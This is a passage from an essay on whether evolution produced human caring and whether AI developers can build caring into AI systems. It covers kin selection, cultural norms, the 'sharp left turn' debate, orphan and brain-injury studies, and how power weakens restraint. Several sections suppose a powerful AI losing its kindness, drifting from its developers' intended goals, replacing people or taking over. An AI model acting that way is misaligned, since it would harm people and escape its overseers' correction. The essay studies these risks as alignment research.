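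Caring may also be simpler to build. In *Unto Others* (1998), Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson compared a parent who wants her child to be well with one who wants only her own pleasure and helps because she expects to enjoy it. The selfish parent fails to help whenever she doubts that helping will feel good. The caring parent doesn't need that belief, so she has one fewer belief to get wrong and decides faster. The philosopher Stephen Stich replied that selection could have given the selfish parent an unshakeable belief that helping is good for her. Real caring therefore had advantages that selection could favour, but it was probably not the only design that would have worked.

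### What culture added

None of this easily explains why someone in Leeds would pay for malaria nets in Malawi, since the people who sleep under the nets are not relatives, neighbours or future partners. Henrich, who led the ultimatum-game study in 15 small-scale societies, thinks much of the explanation is cultural. People learn norms from those around them, and groups whose norms support cooperation tend to grow, win conflicts and attract imitators. This process, called cultural group selection, avoids part of the free-rider problem because newcomers pick up local customs and neighbours punish people who ignore them.

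In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put students in groups of four, gave each student 20 units of money and let them contribute to a common fund. Every unit contributed paid 0.4 to each of the four, so the group gained 0.6 while the contributor lost 0.6. Contributions fell over the rounds. In another version, students could pay one unit to take three from someone else. They punished people who had given little, even though they would never meet them again, and contributions rose.

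Punishment does not guarantee good norms, though. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1992 that it can keep almost any custom in place, even a harmful one. Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues ran a similar game in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), and players in some cities often punished the people who had given the most. Francesco Guala (2012) also pointed out that outside the laboratory, anthropologists have seen little of this costly punishment, and people are more likely to gossip about an offender or avoid him.

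Henrich also gives religion and markets a large role. In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), he and his colleagues found that people who bought more of their food or belonged to a world religion made fairer offers to strangers. Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues (2016) had 591 people in eight communities divide coins in private. Those who believed their god knew about wrongdoing and punished it gave more to distant strangers of the same faith.

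These are correlations, and trade may flourish where people already trust strangers. The historical evidence is even less settled. A 2019 paper in *Nature* concluded that moralising gods appeared only after societies had become large, but its authors retracted it in 2021 after critics showed that they had treated missing records as evidence that such gods were absent. Wealth does not reliably widen concern either, since people in richer countries gave strangers a slightly smaller share in the survey of 60 countries.

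A norm that gods or neighbours enforce can also lead people to help others without caring about them. Culture probably affects caring most when it changes whom people think of as their own, which works only if they already care about somebody.

### Would an AI face the same pressures?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) considers most of these explanations and concludes that they would not make a powerful AI kind to people. Reciprocity lasts only while humans have something to offer; people, for example, seldom cooperate with ravens. Kin selection would lead AI systems to favour one another over humans, who are more closely related to cows than to any AI. (Hendrycks states Hamilton's rule backwards, as if relatedness had to be smaller than the ratio of cost to benefit, but correcting this does not change his conclusion.) A group of only AI systems would also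 outcompete a mixed group unless the humans in the mixed group contributed something. The participant who brought up Skyrms in the *Pretty Good* thread agreed that his explanation does not apply well to AI, since a powerful AI would have little reason to expect its choices to correlate with ours.

The philosopher Peter Singer has argued that moral reasoning gradually led people to extend their concern from family and tribe to other nations and races. It might lead a more intelligent AI to go further. Hendrycks replies that this would protect humans only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and the AI acts on them. An AI convinced that it should maximise total pleasure might decide to replace people with something that experiences pleasure more efficiently.

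In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares argues that kindness helped our ancestors form alliances, but that other traits could have served the same purpose, such as a record of honesty or a mind that others can inspect. This weakens the argument from commitment in particular. Tears and blushes were useful because people could not read each other's minds, and AI systems that could check each other's code would not need them.

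Soares also thinks that human kindness has many settings that could have come out differently, such as how long patience lasts and which kinds of cheating provoke anger. A very different mind with different settings might have something nobody would recognise as kindness. Even an AI that started out kind might not stay that way. If it noticed that it cared only about people in front of its camera, it could resolve the inconsistency by caring about everyone or about no one.

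Pope and Turner answer that developers can study how kindness works without recreating the pressures behind it, as the Wright brothers did with bird flight. Pope thinks developers might also improve on human kindness, just as engineers who understood lift could build aircraft that carry a ton, which no bird can. Choosing the kindest person out of a thousand takes only about ten bits of selection (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10), and that person may be much kinder than average.

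This last point is weaker than it looks, because ten bits is a small amount only for someone who can measure kindness and already has a thousand people to choose from. Another participant replied that humans are kind mainly to each other and much less so to weaker creatures, and guessed that as few as one person in 100 million might be reliably kind to such creatures. Selecting such a person would take about 27 bits if that guess is right. An AI much stronger than people would need this kind of kindness toward weaker creatures.

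Several readers of *Niceness is unnatural* accepted much of Soares's case but still found the human example useful. Byrnes agreed that putting AI systems in a competitive world and hoping that kindness evolves would be a bad idea. He also thinks that copying human drives exactly into an AI would almost certainly go badly, since they may depend on having a human body and childhood, but that a developer who understood those drives could adapt them. Another reader, who had reviewed most of the essays on shard theory, suggested that an AI that already valued altruism would avoid changing itself in ways that destroyed that value, though making the value last until the AI can protect it is probably hard.

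Hendrycks and Soares give good reasons to doubt that a powerful AI would become caring because caring benefits it. They do not show that developers can't build caring in, and Hendrycks is more hopeful about well-designed training objectives, an artificial conscience and outside institutions. Pope and Turner are right that a mechanism can work without the pressures that first produced it. But the Wright brothers could identify a bad wing by measuring its lift in a wind tunnel. Developers have no such test for compassion, since a calculating AI can be just as helpful as a compassionate one.

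## Did evolution hit its target?

Natural selection had no target, but people who argue from human evolution often talk as though it did, and they disagree about what the target was. Whether humans count as a success depends on which target is meant.

| Supposed target | What would count as a hit | How humans have done |
|---|---|---|
| Each individual's inclusive fitness | People spread their genes about as widely as they could | Badly |
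| The size of the species | Humans become numerous and don't die out | Very well so far |
| The separate traits that selection favoured | People still want food, sex and thriving children | Fairly well |
| Caring about others | People want others to do well for their own sake | Fairly well, but nobody set this target in advance |

### The case for failure

The usual evidence that evolution missed its target is that people use contraception and have small families. The world's birth rate fell from about five children per woman in 1950 to a little above two, according to *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, and two-thirds of people live in countries where the rate is too low to sustain the population without immigration. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put the global figure at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990.

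The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think the fall has gone further, and that humanity is probably now below replacement fertility for the first time (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, 2026). The replacement rate is usually given as 2.1, but they put the global figure nearer 2.2 because more children die young in poor countries (reported in Aris, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, 2026). They warn against treating 2026 as the exact date, since the gap between fertility and replacement is smaller than the likely error in the statistics (reported in *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*).

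Poverty does not explain the small families, since Singapore is one of the richest countries in Asia and its fertility rate fell to 0.87 children per woman in 2025. But low birth rates don't prove that people have low evolutionary fitness, because fitness also depends on how many descendants they have in later generations. Parents who have two children and educate them well might have more great-grandchildren than parents who have six. Anna Goodman and colleagues (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested this idea with records of about 14,000 people born in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929. The descendants of people with small families did better at school and earned more, but there were fewer of them.

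A commenter on *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* called sperm donation a more telling example than condoms. A man with two children who fathered 200 more by donating would increase his number of offspring by 10,000 percent. By comparison, the commenter noted, the gene variants that let adults digest milk spread unusually fast with an advantage of only about 5 percent. The commenter thought a man could do this through a British clinic, but British rules limit each donor to ten families. Private donors can have far more children. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered a man who had fathered at least 550 children to stop donating.

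Demand for donated sperm is limited, so if millions of men volunteered to donate, most would father no children this way. Still, hardly any volunteer, and those who do rarely seem to be trying to maximise their descendants.

Soares, whose "sharp left turn" relied on the same comparison, made the point with thought experiments in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). Suppose someone offered to kill you and use your atoms to build a machine that would spread your genes as widely as possible. A person who cared only about genetic fitness would gladly accept. Or suppose your children moved into bodies without DNA. You would probably still love them, although nearly everything that counts toward genetic fitness would be lost.

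One reader objected that such questions can't reveal what people are trying to maximise. Someone who accepted offers like these would put off friends and possible partners, so even a perfect fitness maximiser might say no. This is a fair objection to a survey, but it is weaker when people consider the offer privately and find that they don't want it.

### The case for success

In 2023 the AI writer Jacob Cannell argued in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that evolution did hit its target. He measures success by the number of copies of human genes and says that humans outnumber a typical great ape species by a factor of more than 10,000. This is about right, since there are more than eight billion people and perhaps 250,000 chimpanzees, a ratio of roughly 30,000, although people have increased it by cutting down the chimpanzees' forests.

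Cannell thinks Soares is like an engineer who criticises one part of a machine without checking how well the whole machine works. Most individuals in many species never reproduce, so Cannell considers it irrelevant that a particular man doesn't donate sperm. For him, what matters is that human genes multiplied over the past 10,000 years, even as human brains became enormously more powerful and people used that power mostly to get what they wanted. If what people wanted had seriously conflicted with spreading their genes, he reasons, they would have become too clever to reproduce and died out.

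Cannell sets a low bar, since he counts only extinction as a failure. He also relies on many people having different desires, so that their departures from fitness partly cancel out. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a written debate with a pseudonymous critic, TekhneMakre, he considers what would happen if one medieval person gained magical power over the world. He estimates a 50 to 90 percent chance that the result would still be good for human genes. He says the same odds would mean a dangerously high risk of disaster if a single AI system took over.

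Geoffrey Miller, the evolutionary psychologist who criticised shard theory, gives a fuller account of how genes influence behaviour. Genes cannot react to events, so they have to build reward circuitry that teaches the brain to do useful things. He illustrates the difficulty with a 1991 simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman, in which creatures lived among food, obstacles and predators. Each creature inherited one network that chose its actions and another that judged whether its situation was getting better or worse. The creature learned from the second network's judgements, but that network got no feedback from the environment about what was good. A creature born with bad judgement could therefore learn to run towards predators. Over many generations, selection removed such creatures and left those whose inherited judgements taught them useful behaviour.

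Miller doesn't think evolution could have avoided this problem by giving animals a general desire for fitness. An animal finds out whether its choices increased its fitness only after years, if at all, which is too late to learn much from them. Separate desires for food, mates and safety give it feedback every day. *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* uses taste to illustrate the result. People's liking for sugar suited conditions in which they ate apples and were close to starvation, and they still have it now that chocolate is cheap.

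Miller and Cannell both treat surviving animals as examples of successful alignment, but Miller's account is much less optimistic. In hindsight, evolution appears to have matched brains to genes quite well, but at any point in the past, most attempts were going to fail. Innumerable animals died because they wanted the wrong things, and most species eventually went extinct, though often for reasons unrelated to their desires. AI developers cannot rely on this kind of trial and error if one failure could be fatal.

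### A gene that spreads while its species shrinks

Cannell's case assumes that selection favours larger numbers. TekhneMakre tested this with two imaginary genes. Carriers of gene A have slightly more offspring than others, but every copy of A slightly reduces how many offspring everybody has, perhaps because carriers use up shared food. Carriers of gene B have slightly fewer offspring than others, but every copy of B slightly increases how many everybody has.

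Suppose that individuals inherit the gene from a single parent, that a proportion p of them carry A, that carriers have an advantage s, and that everyone loses a fraction dp of their offspring. The proportion of carriers in the next generation is then

p′ = p(1 + s)(1 − dp) / [p(1 + s)(1 − dp) + (1 − p)(1 − dp)] = p(1 + s) / (1 + sp)

The harm cancels out because carriers and non-carriers suffer it equally. If s is 0.05 and d is 0.3, gene A goes from 1 percent of the population to 99 percent in about 190 generations. If individuals left an average of one surviving offspring at the start, they leave about 1.05 × 0.7 = 0.735 at the end, so the population shrinks by more than a quarter every generation. Gene B, which would have increased the population, disappears.

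Similarly, male house mice with one copy of a stretch of DNA called the t haplotype pass it to about 90 percent of their offspring instead of the usual half. It persists in the wild even though mice with two copies usually die before birth or, if male, are sterile.

Cannell replied that selection works at many levels at once. If gene A drives a species to extinction, A disappears too, so populations with some protection against such genes outlast the others. As evidence, he cited organisms' defences against transposons, pieces of DNA that copy themselves to new places in the genome. Another commenter objected that TekhneMakre's standard gives absurd results, because a gene that reduced a population from a million to ten would get a perfect score if all ten survivors carried it.

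That result is absurd only if we expect selection to produce what we would call success. The evidence from transposons is also ambiguous. Gene drives bias inheritance, as the t haplotype does, and another participant pointed out that genes that don't benefit from a drive gain by suppressing it. Defences could therefore evolve without competition between species.

Selection between species happens, but it has few chances to act. If a mammal species lasts a million years and a generation takes 25 years, selection within the species has 40,000 generations to work in before the species succeeds or fails once. TekhneMakre is therefore probably right that human brains evolved mostly through selection within species. If so, the size of the human population is a poor measure of whether people pursue what selection favoured. The population grew largely because people wanted food, safety and living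 children and became very good at getting them.

TekhneMakre thinks this growth is temporary and that people with enough power will replace their DNA with something else. Cannell says that counting a predicted failure as evidence is circular. But a prediction can rest on what people want now, and some people already say they would gladly leave their biology behind. Cannell hopes for this too, though he was also expecting a child when he wrote.

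### Is fitness a target at all?

Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI, questions the assumption, shared by both sides, that fitness is evolution's target. He argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait. In his example, a breeder likes light-coloured moths and lets mainly those mate. The gene variant for light colour goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, while the variant for dark colour goes from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The breeder was selecting for lightness, and the two fitness values only measure how strong that selection was.

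In nature, the favoured trait can change. When soot blackened English trees, dark moths became harder for birds to see and light moths lost their advantage until the air became cleaner. Selection doesn't even reliably raise average fitness. If a fruit bush evolves a trunk, it can shade its neighbours and take their water. Once all the bushes have trunks, they shade each other, spend much of their energy on wood and produce less fruit than their ancestors did.

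One reader replied that these traits don't change at random. In nature, dark moths become more common when darkness helps them survive and reproduce, so the changing traits are linked by their effect on survival and reproduction. The breeder, however, chooses the colour first, and moths of that colour have more offspring because of his choice. This seems to me a good reason to keep using fitness as a summary of natural selection, but it doesn't mean we should expect any creature to want fitness.

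Sotala also argues that people still want most of what selection made them want. Sexual desire alone was never enough to raise a child to adulthood, because babies die without care, and foragers sometimes killed a child they couldn't support or let it die. Our ancestors therefore also needed a desire to raise children, and most people still have it. Sotala cites a 2022 survey in which 22 percent of people neither had nor wanted children.

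Parents in Western countries have spent more time on childcare even as birth rates have fallen. *Educational Gradients in Parents' Child-Care Time Across Countries* (Giulia Dotti Sani and Judith Treas, 2016) compared time diaries from 11 of these countries. Between 1965 and 2012, average daily childcare time rose from 54 to 104 minutes for mothers and from 16 to 59 minutes for fathers. Changes in what counts as childcare may explain some of the increase, but parental care does not seem to have collapsed along with birth rates.

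The reader who defended fitness answered that old desires can have entirely new effects. People have always feared death and been curious, but for most of history nobody could wipe out a disease; then, within two centuries, they developed vaccines and eradicated smallpox. An AI system might likewise keep the same motives and still behave very differently once it had new powers. Sotala accepted that a goal need not keep producing the results it once did. He rejected only the stronger claim that human history shows an AI would by default depart from its intended goal beyond recognition.

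Katja Grace, an AI risk researcher, proposed a broader target in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*. She argued that selection, in the widest sense, favours whatever lasts, including ideas, tools and rocks at the foot of a mountain. Humanity may one day spread to other galaxies, which would make it one of the most durable things ever to exist. She found it surprising that rough urges suited to life 200,000 years ago might lead to this.

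Her critics gave two good reasons not to find it surprising. First, survival is useful for nearly any goal, so a species that can plan ahead will try to survive almost regardless of what it wants. An AI that wanted to fill the galaxy with paperclips would do the same, and nobody would call that a success for its developers. Second, past rewards don't determine which description of the target is correct. Every successful gene so far has consisted of DNA, so evolution up to now fits "copying hereditary information" and "copying DNA" equally well. If people replace their DNA with another material, they will meet the first description but not the second.

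By the end of the debate with Cannell, TekhneMakre no longer thought it made sense to say that humans are misaligned with evolution, because evolution doesn't plan or prefer one distant future to another. But a modified version of the original warning still applies: a process can select very strongly for one thing and produce a mind that wants something else. Soares agrees that evolution is too incoherent to want anything, but says this shouldn't reassure us, because a powerful AI might regard its developers' muddled wishes in the same way.

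### Drawing the target around the arrow

The argument that engineers can instil caring has a different problem, which is that it counts evolution as having hit a target that selection never specified. TekhneMakre's objection to Cannell applies here too. If we take the most striking result of a search and then declare that it was the target, no search can fail.

A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that evolution could have given an intelligent species any of 100 remarkable traits, each with an independent chance of 3 percent. The chance that at least one appears is

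1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Someone who waits to see which traits appear will nearly always find one to admire, but a trait chosen beforehand will fail to appear 97 times in 100. AI developers face the worse odds because they have to choose caring before they train the system.

The evolutionary process that produced human caring also influenced our admiration for it. Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that if people had grown up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Intelligent bees might cite that sense of duty as proof that evolution can instil good values, just as we might cite caring.

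The objection is weaker than it appears, though. We can describe caring without assuming that it is good, so an observer with entirely different values could still find out whether humans want each other to do well. Selection also favoured parental care, so not every form of caring is a by-product. The objection is strongest for concern about distant strangers, which probably grew out of traits that selection favoured for other reasons.

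A welcome by-product proves that a result is possible. In 1928 a stray mould killed bacteria in one of Alexander Fleming's dishes. This showed that moulds can make antibiotics, but not that a laboratory trying to cure malaria would succeed.

### A larger sample

One way around the problem is to choose the target from the human case and then look for it in other lineages. This works only if those lineages evolved the trait independently. All mammals feed their young on milk, for example, but they inherited this from a common ancestor, so the thousands of species that do it count as only one success.

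Parental care has evolved independently many times. Judith Mank and colleagues (2005), in *Phylogenetic Perspectives in the Evolution of Parental Care in Ray-Finned Fishes*, reconstructed the fishes' family tree and found that care by fathers, by mothers and by both parents each evolved repeatedly. Care also evolved in insects, frogs and the ancestors of birds. So selection can produce parental care from many starting points, at least where offspring survive better with a parent's help.

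Parental care can also be lost. *The evolution of parental care diversity in amphibians* (Andrew Furness and Isabella Capellini, 2019) compared more than 1,300 species and found that guarding eggs, one of the simplest kinds of care, was gained and lost faster than any other kind, while bearing live young was hardly ever lost. Most of these studies record only behaviour, and a fish may fan water over its eggs without wanting anything for them.

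Care can also go together with killing. Burying beetles feed their larvae on the carcass of a small animal, and eat some of the larvae if the carcass can't support them all. In *The evolution of infanticide by males in mammalian societies*, Dieter Lukas and Elise Huchard (2014) collected observations of 260 mammal species and found that males killed infants of their own species in 119 of them, or 46 percent. The true proportion could be higher, since researchers may have missed killings in species they watched less closely.

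A male lion that takes over a pride often kills the cubs, and their mothers then become fertile sooner and bear his own. Lukas and Huchard found infanticide by males mostly in species where a few males do most of the breeding for a limited time, which is when a male gains most from it. Females kill infants too. Lukas and Huchard later found that females do so mainly when another female's young compete with their own for food, shelter or help, and that they sometimes kill the young of close relatives.

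This sample supports only a narrow version of the argument. Selection has repeatedly produced parents that look after their own offspring, but in nearly half of the mammal species in the study, it also produced males that kill young that are not their own. Parental care is therefore weak evidence that engineers can make an AI system care about people who can do nothing for it.

Our closest relatives give mixed evidence about concern for outsiders. Michael Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies than human impacts*, compiled 152 observed, inferred or suspected killings by chimpanzees in 15 of the 18 communities they examined. Most of the victims belonged to other communities. For bonobos they found one suspected killing, though they had data from only four communities. Jingzhi Tan and Brian Hare (2013), in *Bonobos Share with Strangers*,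 found that bonobos would give some of their food to a bonobo they had never met if this let the two interact. When the two couldn't interact, the bonobos still helped the stranger get food that was out of reach, but they didn't give away their own. Chimpanzees and bonobos separated one or two million years ago, so attitudes to strangers can apparently change a good deal in a short evolutionary time.

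### Only survivors can ask

The human case has a further bias, because only a lineage that survived can ask whether evolution succeeded. Suppose there are two hypotheses. On the first, 90 of every 100 intelligent species keep wanting enough children to survive. On the second, only one does. Someone who gave each hypothesis a 50 percent chance, then picked an intelligent species at random and saw that it had survived, would raise the probability of the first to

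(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.99

But we didn't pick our species at random. On either hypothesis, anyone who looks at their own history will find that their ancestors had children. If this is all we learn, the probability stays at 50 percent.

Philosophers disagree about whether that is all we learn. One view, the self-indication assumption, gives more weight to hypotheses on which more observers exist. The first hypothesis implies 90 times as many surviving species, so this view brings the answer back to 99 percent. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012) discuss both approaches in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, which asks whether the evolution of human intelligence shows that engineers can build it. They point out that traits that evolved separately in other lineages can provide evidence without this bias. Parental care in burying beetles also avoids the bias, because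 people would exist to ask the question whether or not beetles fed their larvae.

Cannell acknowledges the problem and offers another answer to it. He says that if intelligent species often lost the desire to reproduce, we might expect to find the ruins of dinosaur or elephant civilisations, and we find none. But TekhneMakre notes that intelligence may be rare, in which case there were no other civilisations to fail. Even if there had been, we might not know. Gavin Schmidt and Adam Frank concluded in *The Silurian Hypothesis* (2018) that an industrial civilisation from many millions of years ago would probably have left little more than unusual chemistry in the rocks.

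This bias affects some kinds of caring more than others. Human babies are helpless for years, so a species like ours could hardly exist without parental care, and its presence in our ancestors is weak evidence about how likely it was to evolve. The bias affects concern for strangers on another continent less, because people could probably have developed language and science, and asked these questions, without such concern.

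## Does caring survive a changed upbringing, brain damage or power?

Most people who care about others grew up in a family, have an undamaged brain and live among people about as powerful as they are. An AI system may have to act in conditions very unlike those of its training, a change that engineers call distribution shift, so it matters whether human caring survives when the usual conditions change. A childhood in an institution or an early brain injury alters how a person comes to care, while power changes the situation of an adult whose values have already formed.

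### Children raised without parents

When Romania's communist government fell in 1989, tens of thousands of children were living in state institutions, with poor food and hardly any individual attention. Two research projects have followed some of these children, or others like them, for decades.

For the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, a randomised trial, researchers recruited 136 children, 22 months old on average, from six institutions. According to *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*, they drew names from a hat to decide which children would move to foster families that the project had selected and trained, and which would stay in ordinary care. Because of the draw, the foster children are unlikely to have been healthier or easier to look after than the others from the start.

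The researchers first looked at attachment, a young child's bond with a particular carer. *Placement in Foster Care Enhances Quality of Attachment Among Young Institutionalized Children* (Smyke, Zeanah and colleagues, 2010) reports that at 42 months, about half of the foster children had a secure attachment, compared with fewer than one in five of those in ordinary care and about two-thirds of children who had always lived with their own families. This is a large effect, but a securely attached child trusts somebody to look after him and may or may not care how that person feels.

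Callous-unemotional traits, meaning a lack of guilt, empathy and concern for others, are closer to the question. Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues (2015), in *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys*, measured these traits at age 12 in the 95 children from the trial who were still available. On average, these children scored higher than 50 others who had never lived in an institution. Among the boys, those who had gone to foster families scored lower than those in ordinary care. The boys who benefited most had foster parents who responded when the boys were upset. The foster parents' warmth did not explain the difference. But the trial did not randomise the foster parents' behaviour, so something else about the responsive ones may have mattered.

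The effect on callousness is less certain than the effect on attachment. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* (Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues, 2023) notes that the two groups' average scores did not differ significantly when boys and girls were combined. Children in ordinary care were 7.2 times as likely to score above a high cut-off, but a result that appears only in one sex or at one cut-off is more likely to be due to chance. However, the trial may understate the harm, because its researchers did not stop anyone from leaving an institution and many children in the ordinary-care group later went to families. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that by about age 12, the children in the trial had spent from 4 to 100 percent of their lives in institutions.

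The English and Romanian Adoptees study, a natural experiment, followed 165 children whom British families adopted from Romania after 1989 and 52 children adopted within Britain. Most of the Romanian children had entered institutions in their first months, and *Do natural experiments have an important future* explains that hardly any child left before the regime fell. The length of a child's stay therefore depended mostly on the child's age in 1989 rather than on how appealing adopters found the child.

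Children who had spent less than six months in an institution did about as well as the British adoptees. Many of the others caught up in growth and development by the age of six, but a substantial minority had lasting problems, including a readiness to go off with strangers. Pasalich and colleagues report that at 15, adoptees from the harshest institutions scored above the usual threshold for raised callous-unemotional traits on their parents' answers, but not on their own. Time spent in an institution made no clear difference to these traits, though longer stays would be expected to raise them if deprivation were the cause.

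A terrible start probably makes people somewhat more callous on average, but many children still show normal empathy after one. Repairing the damage later may be difficult. In another randomised trial that Pasalich and colleagues review, American teenagers in foster care took a six-week course in compassion and afterwards rated themselves no less callous than teenagers on the waiting list. The Romanian evidence suggests that children need some minimum of responsive care and that most families provide it, which may be why twin studies can make upbringing look almost irrelevant to kindness.

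### Damage to the brain

Researchers can't assign brain injuries at random, so the evidence consists of case reports. In 1999 neurologists at the University of Iowa described two adults with early damage to the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead. A vehicle had run over one when she was 15 months old, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the other when he was three months old. Both had normal intelligence, attentive and educated parents, and siblings who turned out well.

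The woman stole, lied and attacked people, and never expressed remorse. When she had a baby, she was dangerously insensitive to its needs. The man also stole and lied, had no lasting friends, and neglected his child. When the neurologists gave them moral dilemmas, both reasoned mainly about how to avoid punishment. Unlike typical psychopaths, they were impulsive in their aggression and childish in their attempts to cover up what they had done. Adults who suffer similar injuries usually become worse at making decisions, but they seldom start stealing or attacking people.

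Ten years later, *Consistency of neuropsychological outcome following damage to prefrontal cortex* (Anderson, Wisnowski and colleagues, 2009) covered every patient on the Iowa register who met the study's criteria and had prefrontal damage from about the first five years of life. Six of the seven had severe social problems. The exception was a nine-year-old girl with damage only on the right side. None of the seven comparison patients, who had childhood damage elsewhere in the brain, had such problems.

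Two of the seven match the 1999 pair in sex and type of injury, so the series probably adds only five new people. The psychologist who rated the patients knew the purpose of the study. The ratings also covered behaviour such as impulsiveness and breaking rules, which can ruin a person's relationships even if he cares about others. A register like this may miss people who had the same injury but grew up without trouble, since they had less reason to see a neurologist.

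A 2014 study came closer to measuring concern for others. It asked participants about 50 imaginary situations, including some in which they could gain at someone else's expense, such as by lying on a tax return or harming an annoying boss. The study compared eight people whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex (its lower middle part) was damaged at age 16 or earlier, nine with early damage elsewhere in the brain, six with ventromedial damage from adulthood, and 12 healthy people (Ulu, 2014, *Egocentric, Thief and/or murderer*). Those with early ventromedial damage approved of the selfish acts more often than any other group, especially if the damage occurred before age five. People injured as adults rejected such acts about as often as healthy people did.

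The patients with early damage still usually approved of telling a lie to save others from harm. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014) reports the researchers' conclusion that these patients appreciate other people's welfare but give it too little weight against their own interests. However, approving of an imaginary lie requires no sacrifice, so this is weak evidence that they care.

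If these small samples are right, a child needs this region to learn to put others first, but an adult can keep much of what they learned without it. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the region links memories of events to the feelings they produced. A boy who snatches a toy sees the other child cry and hears his mother's anger, but without that link he may learn little from either. Concern for others therefore seems to develop in children born blind, but often not in children who lose this small region. The cases also show that intelligence can develop normally while concern for others does not, which is what pessimists about AI expect when training improves a system's abilities.

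### What power does to people

In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Adam Galinsky and colleagues randomly assigned students to write about a time when they had power over someone or a time when someone had power over them, then asked them to draw a capital E on their own foreheads. Of those who wrote about having power, 33 percent drew the E so that it read correctly from their own point of view and backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12 percent of the others. Many people took this as evidence that power makes us forget how things look to others. But the study had only 57 participants, and the difference disappeared when Charles Ebersole and colleagues repeated the experiment at many universities for the replication project *Many Labs 3* (2016).

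The Stanford prison experiment of 1971 has held up no better. Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned students to be guards or prisoners, and some of the guards became cruel within days. In 2019, Thibault Le Texier used the experiment's archives to show that the experimenters had coached the guards on how to treat the prisoners. When Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam set up a mock prison with the BBC, their guards were reluctant to use their authority, and the prisoners overthrew them.

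Researchers have also studied rich people, who usually have more power than poor people. Paul Piff and colleagues reported in 2012 that drivers of expensive cars in California were more likely to cut off pedestrians. But Martin Korndörfer and colleagues (2015) used much larger surveys from several countries and found that people of higher social class gave and volunteered more. James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop put envelopes addressed to someone else through the doors of rich and poor households in a Dutch city, and the rich households returned more of them. After allowing for the pressures of poverty, they found no difference in how much the two groups cared.

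*Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), by Samuel Bendahan and colleagues, reports a less comforting result from an experiment with real money. Some participants were put in charge of others and decided everyone's pay. These leaders could take more for themselves by choosing options that left the group worse off overall, and they did so more often when they had more followers or more options to choose from. Leaders who had scored as honest behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power over time.

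These leaders may have cared about their followers just as much as before. Suppose that someone can gain G by making another person lose L, counts that person's loss at a fraction α of his own, and expects to lose R through retaliation, punishment or a bad name. He will hold back if

αL + R > G

For example, a factory owner could save 10 by removing a safety guard, but a worker would lose 40. If the owner cares about the worker a tenth as much as about himself, αL is 4. A likely fine makes R 8, so the total is 12, which is more than he would save, and he keeps the guard. If he no longer has to fear the fine, the total falls to 4 and he removes the guard, even though he cares about the worker as much as before. Power tends to reduce R. Given the failed replications, it is unclear whether power also reduces α.

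### Rulers with few checks

King Leopold II of Belgium is the most instructive single case because he held two very different kinds of power at once. In Belgium he reigned under a constitution, and during his reign the country restricted child labour and gave many more men the vote. From 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State. His agents there took hostages to force villagers to collect rubber, and soldiers cut off people's hands. Historians cannot count the dead reliably, but some estimates run to millions.

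The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita argues that Leopold treated Belgians better than Africans because he needed Belgians' support. Racism could also explain the difference, if Leopold cared about Belgians and not about Africans, but Bueno de Mesquita points out that Mobutu Sese Seko, who was Congolese, later plundered the same territory. If this is right, Leopold's prosocial behaviour towards Belgians required very little caring and depended on the checks on his power.

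Barbara Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, compared 126 civil wars and collapses of government since 1955. Genocide or political mass murder was about three and a half times as likely to follow under autocracies as under democracies. This correlation doesn't show that ruling makes people callous, because many autocrats had to kill rivals to gain power, so they aren't a random sample of people.

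*Do Leaders Matter?* (Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, 2005) used the deaths of 57 leaders in office, from illness or accident, as a natural experiment. Economic growth often changed afterwards, for better or worse, and the effect was strongest where the leader had faced few constraints. Weak checks therefore make everyone depend on one person's character, which can turn out well or badly. Growth is only a rough sign of whether a ruler cares about anyone, but by the same reasoning, how cruelly people are treated also depends more on the ruler when checks are weak.

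### How ordinary people come to kill

A ruler needs many helpers to carry out a massacre, and most of them are not psychopaths. According to the dehumanisation hypothesis, they can kill because they have stopped seeing their victims as people. In a randomised experiment from 1975, Albert Bandura and colleagues let some students overhear an assistant describing a group of strangers as animals. These students then gave the strangers what they believed were electric shocks, and they chose stronger ones than students who had overheard praise or no description.

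In the inequality, dehumanisation lowers α, or makes people underestimate L by convincing them that the victims feel little. It could also keep inborn reactions from starting, because on Steven Byrnes's account of compassion, another person's pain can feel bad to us only if we register them as someone with feelings.

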